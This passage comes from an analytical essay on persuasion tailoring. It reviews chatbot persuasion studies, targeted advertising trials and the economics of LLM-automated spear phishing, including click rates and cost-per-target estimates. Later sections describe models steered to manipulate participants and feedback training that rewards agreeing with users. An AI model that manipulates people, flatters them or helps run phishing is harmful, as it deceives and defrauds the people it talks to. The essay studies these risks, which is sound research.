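Some of the instructions were to tailor the chatbot's case to the person. One was to find out the participant's moral values and present the issue in those terms. Another was to ask about the participant's views and listen before offering any arguments. Both were less effective than simply instructing the chatbot to be persuasive, by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively. But chatbots with these instructions also made fewer factual claims, since they used some turns to ask questions instead of presenting evidence. Any benefit from this kind of listening didn't make up for the lost information, but the comparison doesn't show whether listening would help if the amount of information stayed the same.

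An experimenter could isolate the effect of adaptation, as suggested earlier for the reward game, by having Ben read the replies the chatbot wrote to Ana on the same issue.

The advantage of conversation over a written message also seems to have mostly faded after a month, at least for the issues in that experiment. People who had talked to GPT-4o were still 3.2 points from the control group, and people who had read its message were 3.0 points away. The gap between the two groups had shrunk from nearly 3 points to 0.2, with a margin of error of more than a point.

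### Differences between people, issues and countries

Argyle and colleagues compared people who began with conservative, liberal and neutral opinions. Some groups moved further than others under every treatment, but within each group the treatments generally did not differ significantly. This is the pattern we would expect if people differ in how easily they are persuaded overall but not in which approach works best on them, although some groups had only about 50 people per treatment.

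Lin and colleagues used a causal forest, a method that searches many recorded traits for those that predict a larger effect. In Canada, the most important trait was trust in AI, and the effect was larger for people who trusted AI more. In Poland, it was age, and the effect was smaller for older people. They describe these analyses as exploratory, and the difference between countries is another reason not to rely heavily on either result. Traits like these help a sender decide whom to contact, but not which approach to use.

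The issue under discussion made a larger difference than any of these traits. Lin and colleagues report that chatbots arguing for opposite sides in the 2024 US presidential election left people only 2.9 points apart. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the gap was 22.7 points among people without extreme views. Most Americans had heard a great deal about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and presumably much less about the proposal. Strong opponents of the proposal moved 14.8 points toward it, while strong supporters moved 5.6 points away. Opponents may have been easier to persuade, or the case in favor may have been stronger. Each group heard only the case against its own view, so the data are consistent with either explanation.

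Some differences between chatbots held across issues. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of four models on both immigration and the minimum wage, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on both. The comparison covers only two issues, and most gaps between adjacent models were about as large as their sampling errors. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if chatbots, like ads, differ in message strength.

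Differences between countries may matter more. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one option. In one condition it was told to use manipulative tactics, and in another it was given only the goal and told not to deceive. A control group read cards with one-sided information. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, in some cases with money.

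Akbulut and colleagues found that using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make the model more successful. They also found significant differences between the three countries and between the three subjects, and they warn that results from one region may not hold in another. This warning matters because most of the other experiments took place in Western countries. But as with the biases in the multi-site replications, part of a difference between countries could come from how online platforms recruit people there, and the studies were adapted slightly to local conditions.

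### Learning from one person over time

Participants in the British experiments were paid, and their conversations typically lasted nine minutes. Nobody in the experiments above spent months with a chatbot that remembered every earlier exchange. Someone who confides in the same chatbot each evening gives it far more personal information than their age, party and a paragraph of opinion. They may also come to trust it as they would a friend, and the loneliness that put people at risk from scammers could make this trust more likely. The small gain from personal data in these experiments is therefore poor evidence of how much such data would add to a chatbot's influence in a long relationship.

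A system could also learn which tactics work on one person from that person's past responses. The reward model in Britain learned from a crowd and then applied what it learned to individuals. A personal version would keep adjusting to a single user, much like the networks tuned to how one participant read handwritten digits.

The British data give a rough idea of how hard it would be for a system to learn which approach works better on a particular person. In one large set of conversations, people's final ratings had a standard deviation of about 16 points after adjusting for their initial opinions. Suppose facts work better than stories by 4 points for one person. If the results of that person's conversations varied as much, a system would need about 250 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some of the 16 points must come from lasting differences between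 people and issues, which would not affect a study of one person. If the remaining noise were 8 points, about 63 conversations of each kind would be enough.

Few people would fill in that many questionnaires about their politics. But a company that runs a popular chatbot could observe what its users click on, buy or come back to. It could also start from a policy that already works on most people and adjust it slightly for each user.

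## Field experiments with targeted advertising

Field experiments place real ads on platforms such as Facebook and record whether people click, buy or vote. The ads appear among photographs of friends, and most people scroll past them. In a survey experiment, participants read a message because the researchers ask them to, and answer questions about it moments later. Field experiments therefore come closer to the conditions a real sender faces, but experimenters often lose control over who sees which ad.

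### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known field evidence for tailoring comes from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook let advertisers select users by the pages they had "liked", but not by personality. The researchers therefore identified Likes typical of each trait, using a database of millions of people who had taken a personality test. Liking "Stargate" was associated with introversion, for example, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

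In a campaign for a British beauty retailer, the researchers wrote some ads for introverts and others for extraverts, and aimed both kinds at both audiences. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases. Another campaign, for a crossword app, used the same design with people high and low in openness to experience. It reached 84,176 people and led to 1,130 clicks and 500 installs. The rates below come from the published counts.

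| Audience | Ad written for | People reached | Clicks per 100,000 | Purchases or installs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introverts | 762,197 | 346 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | Extraverts | 762,218 | 356 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | Extraverts | 814,308 | 316 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | Introverts | 791,270 | 307 | 11.4 |
| High openness | High openness | 29,277 | 1,458 | 478 |
| High openness | Low openness | 27,763 | 1,063 | 537 |
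| Low openness | Low openness | 18,210 | 1,625 | 956 |
| Low openness | High openness | 8,926 | 1,255 | 415 |

Matching the beauty ads to viewers' personalities made no difference to clicks, but people who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy as people who saw a mismatched one. For the crossword app, matching ads got 1.38 times as many clicks and 1.31 times as many installs as mismatched ones.

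These figures compare matching ads with mismatched ones, which exaggerates the gain from tailoring. If the retailer had shown the introverted ad to equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, the rates in the table imply 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people, compared with 15.1 for matching ads. The gain over the best single ad is about 11%, not 54%. It comes entirely from extraverts, whose purchase rate was 14.4 with the extraverted ad and 11.4 with the introverted one, a difference that could be due to chance (P is about 0.10). For the crossword app, the ad written for people low in openness led to the most installs in both audiences. Showing everyone that ad would have produced about 746 installs per 100,000, slightly more than the 717 from matching. Tailoring did increase clicks by about 14% over the best single ad, but an app company presumably cares more about installs.

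In a third campaign, the researchers advertised a puzzle game to players of similar games, who tended to be introverted. An ad that offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day led to 15% more installs per person reached than the company's usual ad, which promised intense action. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the new ad may have done better because it suited introverts or because it appealed more to people in general. Matz and colleagues say that further analyses show general appeal was not the only reason.

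### How the platform chose who saw each version

Critics objected that none of these campaigns randomly assigned people to ads. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system determined which members of each audience saw which ad, and one person could see several versions. Such systems tend to show an ad to the people they predict will respond to it, so the groups that saw different ads may have differed from the start.

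A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, whichever ad they see, half of the introverts are keen shoppers who buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000, and the other half buy at a rate of 4. If keen shoppers make up three quarters of the introverts who see the introverted ad but only one quarter of those who see the extraverted ad, the introverted ad will appear to produce 16 purchases per 100,000 and the extraverted ad 8. These are almost exactly the rates for introverts in the table, even though the two ads in this example are equally effective.

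The researchers replied that Facebook's sorting was extremely unlikely to explain the effects of matching ads to personality across several studies with different methods. The sales results give them some support, because introverts and extraverts each bought more after seeing the ad matched to their personality, whereas a system that simply favored one ad would have raised its sales in both audiences. But Facebook's system predicts separately for each person and ad, so it could favor different ads in different audiences.

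Other critics attributed the results to the quality of individual ads rather than the targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues dispute this in *Reply to Sharp et al*. Quality alone can't explain the beauty results, because a better ad should outperform the other in both audiences. Quality explains more of the crossword installs, where one ad outperformed the other in both.

The researchers also encouraged others to repeat the work with Facebook's new tools for A/B tests, which compare two versions of an ad. These tools divide the audience into separate groups, but the delivery algorithm still selects who within each group sees the ad. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of an ad from the effect of the algorithm's selection of viewers.

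Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, propose adding a third group to separate the two. Let Y(a, s) be the average outcome when people see ad a and the algorithm delivers it as it would deliver ad s. An ordinary test compares Y(A, A) with Y(B, B). In the third group, people see ad A, but the algorithm receives the information attached to ad B, which gives Y(A, B). The total difference then splits into two parts:

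Y(B, B) − Y(A, A) = [Y(A, B) − Y(A, A)] + [Y(B, B) − Y(A, B)]

The first bracket is the effect of the algorithm and the second is the effect of the visible ad. The split is valid only if the algorithm delivers to the third group as it would deliver ad B. Experimenters can check this by comparing the audiences.

In a campaign on Meta, one ad contained text aimed at women. The algorithm's response to this text raised women's share of the views by 2.07 percentage points, while the visible text lowered it by 0.68 points. An ordinary test would have shown only the net increase of 1.39 points, without separating the two effects. The experiment measured who saw the ad, not whether it persuaded them, but the same design could measure purchases.

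### Tailored text inside a delivery system

If a platform already sends each ad to people likely to respond, rewriting the ad for them may add little. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested ads by three language models from 2024 on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. The ads promoted a travel article to four audiences: women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or older. For each audience, the researchers compared a picture without text, a general text and three tailored texts. The first tailored text adapted the tone, the second added themes that might interest the audience, and the third emphasized details from the article suited to the audience.

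Meta's A/B tool split each audience into groups, but its algorithm then chose who in each group saw the ads, so exposure was not fully randomized. None of the three kinds of tailoring had a significant overall effect on engagement, which included likes, comments and shares. Among older people, 14% engaged with the ad in an adapted tone and 19% with the general text. Across all four audiences, about 22% of people engaged with the tailored texts and about 21% with the general one. With this many people, the true effect of tailoring could be anything from a small loss to a gain of about 3 percentage points. About 21% also engaged with the picture alone, so the text seems to have mattered little in any form.

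The tailored texts did influence the algorithm. In another experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues set no age or gender restrictions and let Meta decide who in the country saw each ad.

| Ad | Share of intended audience with picture alone | Share with text in an adapted tone | Share with added themes | Share with selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For women | 37% | 46% | 41% | 41% |
| For people aged 18 to 24 | 41% | 41% | 46% | 49% |
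| For people aged 55 or older | 14% | 8% | 8% | 15% |

Writing for women brought the ad to more women, but two ways of writing for older people nearly halved the share of older people who saw it. A sender who tailors a text can therefore unintentionally change who sees it, sometimes reaching fewer of the people it was written for.

These results fit the idea that the platform's sorting leaves little for tailoring to add, but proving it would require delivering the same ads at random and checking whether tailoring then helped more. The researchers also surveyed 800 people about which ads they preferred. Men, women and young adults most often chose the general text, although it did no better than the others on the platform.

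### Choosing recipients and changing the message

Advertisers use "targeting" both for choosing whom to reach and for changing what people are told. Choosing whom to reach can help even if people differ only in general susceptibility, while changing the message helps only if there are match effects. In the first example with Ana and Ben, tailoring gained nothing because message A was the better one for both. A sender who can reach only one of them should still choose Ana, for a shift of 10 points instead of the average of 8.

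The crossword campaign shows the same contrast, if its rates are accurate. Matching the ad to the audience produced no more installs than showing everyone the ad for people low in openness. But showing that ad only to people low in openness would have led to 956 installs per 100,000 instead of 746, or 28% more. Some of that increase may reflect a good match between the ad and its audience, but the advertiser would need only one ad to benefit.

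Choosing recipients helps most when a sender can reach only a small part of the population, as is usual in advertising. It helps much less when the sender needs to persuade everyone, because the sender must still persuade the resistant people. A platform with many advertisers can also match people to products, by showing running shoes to runners and toys to parents. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For some users, the extension replaced microtargeted ads with untargeted ones, and clicks fell sharply. This is good evidence that people want different things, but it does not show that a shoe company would gain by rewording its ad for each runner.

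### Political advertising and voter turnout

Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of digital advertising on turnout*, avoided the problem of delivery by randomizing voters before the platforms were involved. Acronym, a left-leaning organization, spent $8.9 million on ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden during the 2020 US presidential campaign. It selected 2 million persuadable voters in five closely contested states and withheld its ads from a random group of them. The platforms' later decisions about who saw the ads were part of the program being tested, so they could not bias the comparison between the two groups. Over eight months, the program delivered an average of 754 ad views per voter in the treatment group.

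On average, the advertising changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.17. The researchers also grouped voters by their predicted support for Trump, scored from 0 to 100. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among those scoring 30 to 40 and fell by 0.3 points among those scoring 60 to 70. The difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant (P = 0.036), though neither change is clear by itself. The difference was larger for early voting, at 1.0 point, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

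Turnout moved in opposite directions in the two groups, so the ads probably had different effects on their inclination to vote. However, the ads may have lowered both groups' opinion of Trump, which could have made his supporters less eager to vote and his opponents more eager. Both changes would help Biden, so Acronym would have had no reason to send the two groups different messages. The trial did not measure whom people voted for, and it compared the whole program with no program, so it cannot show whether tailored ads would have done better.

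*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger effects in the 2016 election, but the study was not randomized. About 13,500 Americans installed a tool that recorded the ads they saw during the six weeks before the election. The researchers identified 59,771 ads that discouraged voting, for example by calling for a boycott or giving false information, and checked official records of who voted. Non-white voters in mostly non-white counties of closely contested states received a disproportionate share of these ads.

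After adjusting for 35 characteristics, including income, party and past voting, the researchers found that turnout was 65.9% among people who saw such ads and 67.8% among those who did not. The gap was wider in some groups, reaching 17.3 points among non-white voters in mostly non-white counties of contested states.

Kim and colleagues argue that people don't choose which ads they see, which removes one source of bias. But sponsors and platforms do, and if they target people already unlikely to vote, turnout will be lower among viewers even if the ads have no effect. Adjusting for 35 characteristics reduces this bias only as far as those characteristics capture how the viewers were chosen. The result also depends on the comparison group. Viewers' turnout was not significantly lower than that of people who saw only other political ads, or of people who saw no political ads. The researchers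 checked for hidden differences and tested whether the ads appeared to affect turnout in 2012, before anyone had seen them. They consider their results robust but urge caution about cause and effect.

The 17-point gap is hard to reconcile with the randomized trial, in which hundreds of ad views per person changed turnout by less than a point. Lies about how to vote could affect turnout more than ordinary attack ads, and the groups that received them may have been unusually vulnerable. Still, selection and chance probably account for much of the gap. If the ads did have a larger effect on the targeted groups, the messages may have suited those groups, or the groups may have been easier to discourage from voting by any means.

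### Small effects and rare outcomes

Survey experiments guarantee that people see the message, and they measure its effect before it can fade. Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find. In the field, people ignore ads, forget them before election day and see competing ones. Another objection to field trials is that their doses are too small. Aggarwal and colleagues quote a pollster who compared such trials to testing the health effects of eating a single potato chip. Their trial largely answers this objection, though voters in contested states were seeing so many other political ads that one more campaign may have added little.

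Field results are also noisier, because a purchase or a vote carries much less information than a rating from 0 to 100. At the sales rates of the beauty campaign, an advertiser would need about 12 million people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement over the best single ad. Voting is more common than buying, but campaigns have tiny effects on turnout. If one version of a campaign raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points and a tailored version did 70% better, a trial would need about 500,000 voters per version to detect the difference, or somewhat fewer if it used their past voting records to reduce noise.

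Unlike a survey, a large randomized trial can show whether a campaign changes real behavior. But none of the trials above randomly assigned people to either a tailored campaign or the best single message, so they don't show how much tailoring adds. An organization could run that comparison by randomly dividing a list of voters before giving it to the platform, much as Acronym did. *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, a set of recommendations by 31 researchers, mentions the option of assigning whole geographic districts instead. This also prevents the algorithm from choosing the groups, but there are far fewer districts than voters, so small effects would be even harder to detect.

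## Fraud and phishing: the cost and return of tailoring

Fraud provides more direct evidence about exploits than most persuasion experiments do, because paying a fake invoice is clearly an error, while changing one's opinion of a candidate may not be. But if tailoring a message takes more work than the extra money is worth, a sensible fraudster will send everybody the same one, even if people differ greatly in what fools them.

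### When tailoring pays

Let p₀ be the chance that a generic message succeeds with a target, p₁ the chance that a tailored one does, V the value of a success and c the added cost of tailoring per target. Tailoring pays if

(p₁ − p₀) · V > c

Suppose tailoring raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% and each success yields $500. The extra 0.4 percentage points are worth an average of $2 per target, so tailoring pays if it costs less than $2 per target.

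In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) value a fraudster's time at the average hourly wage, which they put at $34.55 in the United States and $5.47 in Russia. Half an hour of research by a person therefore costs $17.28 in the United States or $2.74 in Russia, while their software researched a target and wrote the email for about four cents. At that price, tailoring would pay even if it produced only one extra victim per 12,500 targets.

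A fraudster can also tailor a message to a group of similar people, which spreads the cost of research over all of them. If half an hour of work at the American wage produces a message that suits 25 members of a university department equally well, the cost falls to 69 cents per target and tailoring is profitable again.

All of this assumes a fixed list of targets. A fraudster who can always find more people to write to would gain more by spending the half hour contacting them than by tailoring a message.

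### Herley's two arguments

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 paper by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Threatpost's account of his argument, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, explains that sending ten million phishing emails costs little more than sending five million. Targeted attackers can't match this reach, so they have to pick people worth far more than average. That works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them.

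Suppose a mass attacker reaches 10,000 people in the time a targeted attacker needs for one. With the success rates above and $500 per victim, the mass attacker earns $5,000. The targeted attacker has a 0.5% chance of success, so they would need to take $1 million from a victim to earn as much on average. Researching a target by hand could make sense against the finance director of a large company, but not against most people.

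Herley's other argument concerns the advance-fee scam, in which a stranger promises a fortune and asks for a payment to release it. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) addresses why scammers keep using a story that so many people recognize. Herley argues that sending emails takes little effort, but answering replies takes time, which is wasted if the person later backs out. An absurd opening deters skeptical people from replying, so most of those who do reply are unusually likely to pay. The rarer such people are, the smaller the share of them a scammer can profitably pursue.

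A made-up example shows how this works. A scammer writes to a million people, and each victim eventually pays $2,000.

| Opening message | Replies | Victims | Profit if each reply costs $20 to follow up | Profit if each reply costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,000 | 80 | −$40,000 | $159,000 |
| Implausible | 200 | 50 | $96,000 | $99,980 |

The implausible scam message is nearly the opposite of a universal exploit, because it fails with almost everyone, as the scammer intends. Mass fraud in general can be profitable even if a message fools only one person in a thousand, because sending it costs almost nothing. The huge volume of identical scam emails therefore doesn't show that people share the same weaknesses.

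Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed to support his explanation. Perhaps the Nigerian story survives because inexperienced scammers cannot produce anything better, while a smaller number of more plausible emails earn more.

### Machines that do the research and the follow-up

In his first argument, Herley assumes that tailoring takes labor for each target. Software that tailors an email for a few cents makes tailored attacks scalable too, so the attacker no longer needs to find rich victims. In his second argument, he assumes that following up on replies takes labor. In the example, the plausible message becomes the better choice once following up on a reply costs less than about $6, and a chatbot might easily do it for less. Scammers would then have less reason to put off people who laugh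 at the Nigerian story, and those people would start to receive scams written to convince them.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that developing software like theirs would also take about 260 hours, worth $16,120. Under their middle revenue assumptions, a fraudster working at the Russian wage would have to target about 10,200 people to recover that cost. Their estimate excludes the time needed to turn a click into money, which may still require people. The experiments below also measure only the response to a first email, so they test the cost of research but not of follow-up.

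### Tailored emails and a single good one

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers sent each person one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, adapted from real spam | 12% |
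| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by machine | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections where needed | 56% |

The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates. The experts did not tailor their email to individuals, so these rates do not show whether machines tailor phishing as well as experts do. The experts wrote one invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects and sent it to everyone in their group. The machine looked up each person and produced an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases, but its emails did no better than the experts' single email.

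The 42-point lead over the generic email is therefore weak evidence of match effects. Most of it could come from offering students and researchers something they want, and the experts did that without knowing who any of them were. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference between the tailored emails and the experts' single email could be as large as 28 points in either direction. Among people who explained their reaction, about 40% in the machine-written groups said that personalization had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. This suggests that they noticed the tailoring, but it doesn't show that they would have ignored a good email without it.

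### A field trial at a German university

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial with more precise results. They emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They found public information about 4,010 of them and randomly assigned this group to generic or tailored emails. The other 3,731 received only generic ones. The generic emails were either a fake password notice like those in earlier training or a machine-written survey invitation. The rates below are shares of delivered emails, calculated from the published counts.

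| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written, to people without public information | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |
| Generic, machine-written, to people without public information | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Generic, human-written, to people with public information | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, machine-written, to people with public information | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Tailored by machine | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
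| Tailored by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

In a phishing study by Czybik and colleagues, machine tailoring less than doubled the click rate among people with public information about them, from 5.9% for generic emails to 10.0% (which counts undelivered emails in the total). They conclude that tailoring almost tripled the rate, but their baseline of 3.9% comes mostly from people without public information, who never received a tailored email and clicked on generic ones less often. Compared with the better of the two generic emails, tailoring raised the rate by 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

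Even that comparison gives tailoring an advantage, because the emails also differed in topic. The tailored ones mostly concerned conferences, collaborations and seminars, while the generic ones concerned a password and a survey. An attractive conference invitation sent unchanged to everybody might have worked as well as the tailored emails, as the experts' single invitation did in the smaller study. Finding the best generic email would have required testing many of them first, which nobody did.

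The human expert had the same public information as the machine and spent seven minutes on each email, five on research and two on writing. With 99 recipients, the expert's true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%, but it was clearly higher than the machine's. The machine therefore did not make full use of that information. Czybik and colleagues chose small models that an attacker could run privately, and they expect better models to narrow the gap.

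Machine-written emails did not get more clicks when they were based on more information about the recipient. People with short and medium profiles clicked 12.7% and 12.1% of the time, but people with the longest profiles clicked only 6.3% of the time. Emails based on long profiles repeated fewer specific details and strayed further from the recipient's interests. People with extensive public profiles may also be more careful with email, though they were not significantly less likely to click on the generic messages.

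All employees had received a warning that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the rates. The university also exempted the emails from its spam filter, so a real campaign might have reached fewer people.

These results don't show how much of the risk comes from machines writing well and how much from tailoring. Czybik and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment on 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails by GPT-4 got click rates of up to 44%, while emails by humans using psychological techniques reached 79%. They also cite *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which compared machine-written and human-written phishing on about 9,000 university employees without tailoring the emails to individuals. They say the machine could match the human writers. A fraudster who writes badly, or doesn't write in the victim's language, could therefore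 gain from using a machine even when sending everyone the same text.

### Details that help and details that hurt

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested which details matter by showing 180 American workers eight machine-written phishing emails each. The emails used increasing amounts of information that the workers had supplied about their jobs. The participants knew the emails were fake, so the figures below show what people said they would do.

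| Information used | Convincingness, 0 to 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the last level clearly raised the share of participants who would open the link. It also used the information that is hardest to obtain, which participants had given the researchers about their projects. An attacker who relies on web searches would often have to guess these details.

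Wrong guesses about the recipient can make a tailored email less convincing. When participants explained their judgments, a third of their comments about personal details were negative. One email mentioned lesson plans to someone who said they didn't do any, and another named a team that didn't exist. Some participants found the request itself odd, because a colleague would have called or used the company's chat program. Mistaken assumptions about the reader may also have weakened the tailored versions of GPT-4's political messages.

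Tailoring may also help an attacker with people who don't click. Among them, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of tailoring to 28% at the highest, while the share who would delete it without reporting it rose from 14% to 20%. This helps the attacker because one report can alert a whole company.

### What a click has to be worth

We can estimate when tailoring pays by combining the German click rates with the wages that Heiding and colleagues used. Compared with generic messages, machine tailoring produced 4.5 more clicks per hundred emails and cost about 3 cents per email, while human tailoring produced 18.4 more and took seven minutes per email. The table shows the minimum a click must be worth for each method to pay.

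| Who tailors the email | Added cost per email | Smallest value of a click that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | $0.03 | $0.66 |
| Person at the Russian wage | $0.64 | $3.50 |
| Person at the American wage | $4.03 | $22 |

Nobody has good data on the actual value of a click. Heiding and colleagues estimate it by multiplying $136, their figure for the average proceeds from a victim, by the share of clicks that lead to a sale in ordinary marketing. Their low, middle and high estimates are 82 cents, $3.20 and $10.74 per click. On the middle estimate, machine tailoring is profitable and human tailoring is not, even though the human's emails got more than twice as many clicks. If a click is worth more than about $4.40, a person at the Russian wage earns more per target than the machine, so human tailoring can still be profitable against valuable targets.

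Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Their model assumes 30 minutes of labor for every email in the expert group, although the experts sent the same email to everyone in that group. On the middle estimate and at the Russian wage, the experts lose $2 an hour and the AI makes $94.80. If the half hour is instead spread over 25 recipients, the experts make about $81 an hour, and with 30 recipients they would make slightly more than the AI. Heiding and colleagues argue that one email would work less well on a larger and more varied group, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The cheapest alternative to AI tailoring may be one well-written email for each type of person.

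### Recorded losses in 2025

Crime statistics should show what fraudsters do outside experiments. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for 85% of the losses. The number of complaints rose more slowly, by 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

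The center sorts complaints by type of crime rather than by whether the criminal tailored the message, so any division into mass and tailored fraud is partly guesswork. Phishing and related impersonation brought the most complaints, 191,561, and much of it is presumably mass mailing. Investment scams brought only 72,984 complaints but $8.6 billion in losses, or about $118,000 per complaint. At that rate, a scammer can afford to spend many hours talking with each victim. Such a scam may begin with an identical message to thousands of people and become personal only once somebody answers, as Herley's model would predict.

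Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, is more clearly tailored from the start. It depends on knowing who works with whom, and Francia and colleagues note that it has the highest median losses in the FBI's data. That also fits Herley's account, since companies move large sums and often publish the names of the people who handle them. Czybik and colleagues cite figures from the security company Barracuda Networks, in which spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells protection against such attacks, and attackers may choose richer targets for spear phishing, so these figures don't show how much the tailoring itself adds.

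The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average, but that may only reflect the large share of investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI.

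The FBI describes both tailored and untailored uses of AI in fraud. A cloned voice of someone's grandson works on one family, while a fake social media profile can be used on hundreds of victims. The total for AI-related fraud therefore does not measure tailored fraud.

It is also hard to say how complete that total is. The FBI warns that it may be too low, and victims usually can't tell whether a machine wrote an email. Some complaints could mention AI for other reasons, such as a scam that offered shares in an AI company. Many victims of any kind of fraud never report it. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that puts true American losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the reported figure. The group's estimates for cryptocurrency and AI-related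 fraud are also about seven times the reported ones, so it seems to apply one multiplier to everything. A single multiplier can't show whether victims of tailored fraud are less likely than others to notice or report it.

Francia and colleagues conclude that existing reports can't show whether phishing is becoming more tailored, because they count different things, such as complaints or confirmed breaches. One year of figures on AI can't show a trend either. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from about 300,000 in 2023 (Heiding and colleagues' figure) to 191,561 in 2025, while total losses kept growing. Criminals sending fewer crude emails and more convincing ones could explain this, but so could better spam filters, changes in how the FBI classifies complaints, or victims tired of reporting.

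### Why small effects may be enough

Tailoring could become common even if it barely improves results. In the British experiments on political persuasion, giving a chatbot personal data made it about 5% more persuasive. If tailoring raised a scam's success rate of 0.1% by the same proportion, and each victim lost $500, the scammer would gain an extra 2.5 cents per target. That would not quite cover the 3 cents the German researchers paid per email. Tailoring would become profitable if the price of computing fell by a fifth, or if the average victim lost a little over $600.

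Fraudsters may also vary their messages to evade spam filters, whatever the recipient's psychology. Many filters check for text that appeared in earlier messages, and Heiding and colleagues point out that an email written afresh for each person gets past them. An attacker could therefore profit from a million different versions even if every version misled people equally well. In the German trial, the university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it, though defenders could have looked for the sender names the researchers reused.

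The prevalence of tailored fraud is weak evidence of how much people differ, because it also depends on the cost of tailoring. When researching a target took half an hour, mass fraud dominated even if tailored messages worked five times as well. At a few cents per target, tailored messages could replace identical ones even if they worked only slightly better.

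## Language models trained on human approval

Training a language model on human approval makes any behavior that earned approval more common, whether it worked on nearly every rater or only on a few. Nobody calculates whether tailoring the behavior to particular raters is worthwhile, as a fraudster can.

Whether training finds universal or personalized exploits depends largely on what the model can tell about the person giving feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on average across all raters. A model trained on feedback from its own users has information about the person it is talking to, and could learn different tricks for different people.

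### Tricks that work on average

Agreeing with the user is the best-studied candidate for a trick that works across people. Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. It used an AI grader to score how far each answer endorsed the user's claims.

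| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
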